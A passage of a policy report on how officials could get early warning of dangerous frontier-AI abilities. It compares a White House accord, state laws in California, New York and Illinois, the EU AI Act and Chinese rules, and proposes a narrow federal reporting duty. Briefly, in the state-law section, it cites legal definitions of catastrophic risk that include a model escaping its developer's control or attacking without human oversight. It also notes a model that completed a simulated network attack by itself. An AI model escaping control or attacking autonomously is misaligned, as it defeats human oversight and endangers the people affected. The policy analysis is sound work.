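- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

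The auditors have no deadline to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign it.

The accord could still help with warning, because it should give each company staff whose job is to know what its models can do. Some of what those staff learn may reach officials informally, since Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines.

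### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have binding laws for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

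All three laws cover internal use. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

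New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers' published safety plans must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Before developing a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a statement with the Department of Financial Services. The filing comes early enough to serve as a warning, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership. The final law dropped the outside audits included in an earlier version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

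Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed gives auditors unredacted access to whatever they reasonably need, but state officials receive only a redacted report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so its reputation is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

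None of these laws requires a developer to report a model's military value. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
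- commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape its developer's or user's control

The second category would not cover a cyber unit directing a model's attacks, although that is the most obvious military use. Mythos Preview might have qualified because it could complete a simulated network attack by itself. The encryption findings probably would not have, since discovering a mathematical weakness is not an attack. Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

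Under the incident rules, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal and use a frontier model, and unless someone was killed or injured as a result, the developer would have no duty under this clause to tell anyone.

Even a useful quarterly summary on internal use might not reach agencies such as the NSA. California's law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but it has no similar clause for these summaries, so they could stay in a state emergency office.

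### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has the closest current equivalent to the 2023 order. The developer of a general-purpose model for the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, so the notice can be due before training starts. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, but DeepSeek's V3 would still have been below it. The Act also empowers the Commission, from August 2026, to demand documents, test models and fine developers.

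However, the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research before a model goes on the market. The Commission does not run member states' defence, so its notices might never reach a defence ministry. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, as rules that make developers disclose how they manage risks.

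In China, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules are mainly meant to control content and do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

China's general security laws reach further. A 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work, and since 2021 makers of network products have had to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. On paper, Beijing could demand to see an unreleased model or an unpublished discovery, but there seems to be no public record of how often it does so.

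| Instrument | What officials could learn | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | Planned training runs, protection of weights, safety-test results | From before training | Yes, until January 2025 |
| CAISI and AISI testing | Measured abilities, sometimes with safeguards off | Before release, if the developer agrees | No |
| June 2026 order | Cyber abilities | During development if the developer asks, or up to 30 days before partners get access | No |
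| White House accord | Nothing directly | No report to government | No |
| California law | Risks from internal use, serious incidents | About every three months; 15 days for most incidents | Yes |
| New York law | Company ownership, serious incidents | Before development; 72 hours for incidents | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Risks from internal use, serious incidents, redacted audits | About every three months; 72 hours for incidents; yearly audits from 2028 | Yes, from January 2027 |
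| EU AI Act | Large training runs, how developers manage risks | Within two weeks of knowing a run will pass the threshold | Yes |

The binding American laws mostly concern accidents and crimes, while the instruments that measure abilities of military interest are voluntary.

### Agencies as customers and competitors

An agency that examines a model to get warning can also use what it finds. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it significant that the June order put a spy agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of judging commercial models.

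Three days after that order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company that shows the NSA an unreleased model is therefore also showing it to a customer under pressure to adopt AI quickly and with few restrictions.

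Offensive use can harm the people whom the warning was meant to protect. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool to exploit it. Someone stole the tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many users had not installed it.

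A civilian tester could reduce this risk by passing on its results but not the model. The June order also lets developers set conditions on use and confidentiality when they give access. Neither step would stop an agency from learning what is possible, and the state needs the best models to find flaws in its own systems. Requiring officials to report any flaw to the software's maker, unless senior officials approve an exception, would deal with most of the remaining danger. The United States already has a committee that weighs such cases, but it works largely in secret.

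### Secret review

Officials finished the voluntary review framework by 1 August, as the June order required. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a government briefing. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had already called the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

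The NSA's criteria are classified too, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. If officials are also holding models back, outsiders can't tell whether they do so for security or to punish a company they dislike. This is a serious worry because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over contract terms in the same year.

The test questions must stay secret, because publishing them would help developers train for the test and show attackers what to aim for. But officials could publish the framework, the number of models reviewed and the length of any delays without revealing the questions. They could give the details of individual cases to the intelligence committees in Congress.

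### Leaks

A description of what an unreleased model can do would be valuable to competitors and spies. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the June order's intellectual-property protections before taking part, because officials still had to negotiate the details.

The state laws contain some sensible precautions. California limits its internal-use summaries to officials who need to know and exempts them from public-records requests. The Illinois Senate text lets a developer restrict auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on its premises.

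The safest report of a discovery like a weakness in encryption would leave out the method. The company could instead prove its claim by demonstration. For instance, the NSA could send it a large number that nobody else has factored, and returning the correct factors would show that its method worked. This would be harder if exploiting the weakness took enormous computing power, but the company could factor smaller numbers and estimate the computing power needed for larger ones.

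### Companies that report less or leave

A company that fears a pause may delay reports, avoid tests or stay outside a voluntary framework. Ropes & Gray expects some pressure to join, because voluntary rules that most of an industry follows tend to become the expected standard.

Moving abroad seems less likely. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use. Large data centres are also slow to build and impossible to move. A company could more easily put one sensitive research team in another country.

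The best reply is to keep the duty to report narrow and make reporting safe. A rule could state that a report does not by itself allow officials to stop the research. Employees also need a protected way to report when their company does not. California protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they warn of catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. A mathematician who found a weakness in encryption might not be protected. MultiState reports that New York's final law has no whistleblower protection.

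### Signals to rivals

A Chinese analyst might conclude from the June order that American AI companies are part of the military, because it has an intelligence agency inspecting commercial models before release. American officials draw much the same conclusion about Chinese companies from China's policy of military-civilian fusion. Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency, which could separate American AI from the rest of the world's.

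Independent or civilian evaluators would look less threatening, particularly if they published their methods and some results, as AISI does. Such openness partly conflicts with preventing leaks, but the more a government hides its reviews, the more military they look. American companies already supply models for classified networks and for Maven, however, so pre-release testing probably adds little to the suspicion Chinese officials must already have.

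### A minimal arrangement

A reporting rule could be much narrower than the objections assume and still have covered both 2026 cases. It might apply when a developer has good reason to believe that a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in widely used software with little expert help, or that someone has found a practical weakness in encryption now in use. Both are software cases, which are the hardest to observe from outside. The rule would not cover drone guidance or most commercial progress.

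Parts of such an arrangement already exist:

| Requirement | What exists |
|---|---|
| A trigger that does not depend on release | Developers may submit unreleased models under the June order, but nothing covers discoveries |
| Tests during training and before wide internal use | The accord promises monitoring during training; state laws require plans for reviewing catastrophic risks before extensive internal use |
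| A deadline of days | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, for serious incidents only |
| A federal office with the right experts | The NSA and CAISI |
| A quick route to people who can make repairs | The June order's cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates repairs with industry |
| Limits on agencies and protection for those who report | Negotiated conditions on access; protection for some employees in California |

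The main gap is that companies don't have to report a discovery or a dangerous ability to the federal government, regardless of what they plan to release. Congress could probably require this without creating a licensing system, since the experts and several of the procedures are already in place.

The rule might not have gained much time in 2026. If Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in early March and needed two weeks to test it, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by about 20 March, 18 days before the public announcement. But Anthropic's voluntary briefings may have come just as early, in which case the rule would have gained no time. The same could be true of the encryption findings. The rule would matter far more with a company that preferred not to disclose its findings.

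Regular testing could reveal the first sign earlier. The warning margin calculated earlier for the encryption findings was between −9 and −6 months. If tests had shown two months sooner that models were close to finding such weaknesses, and companies had begun replacing their encryption at once, the margin would have been between −7 and −4 months. Cutting the replacement time from 12 months to six would have helped more, raising the margin to between −3 and 0 months even without the earlier sign.
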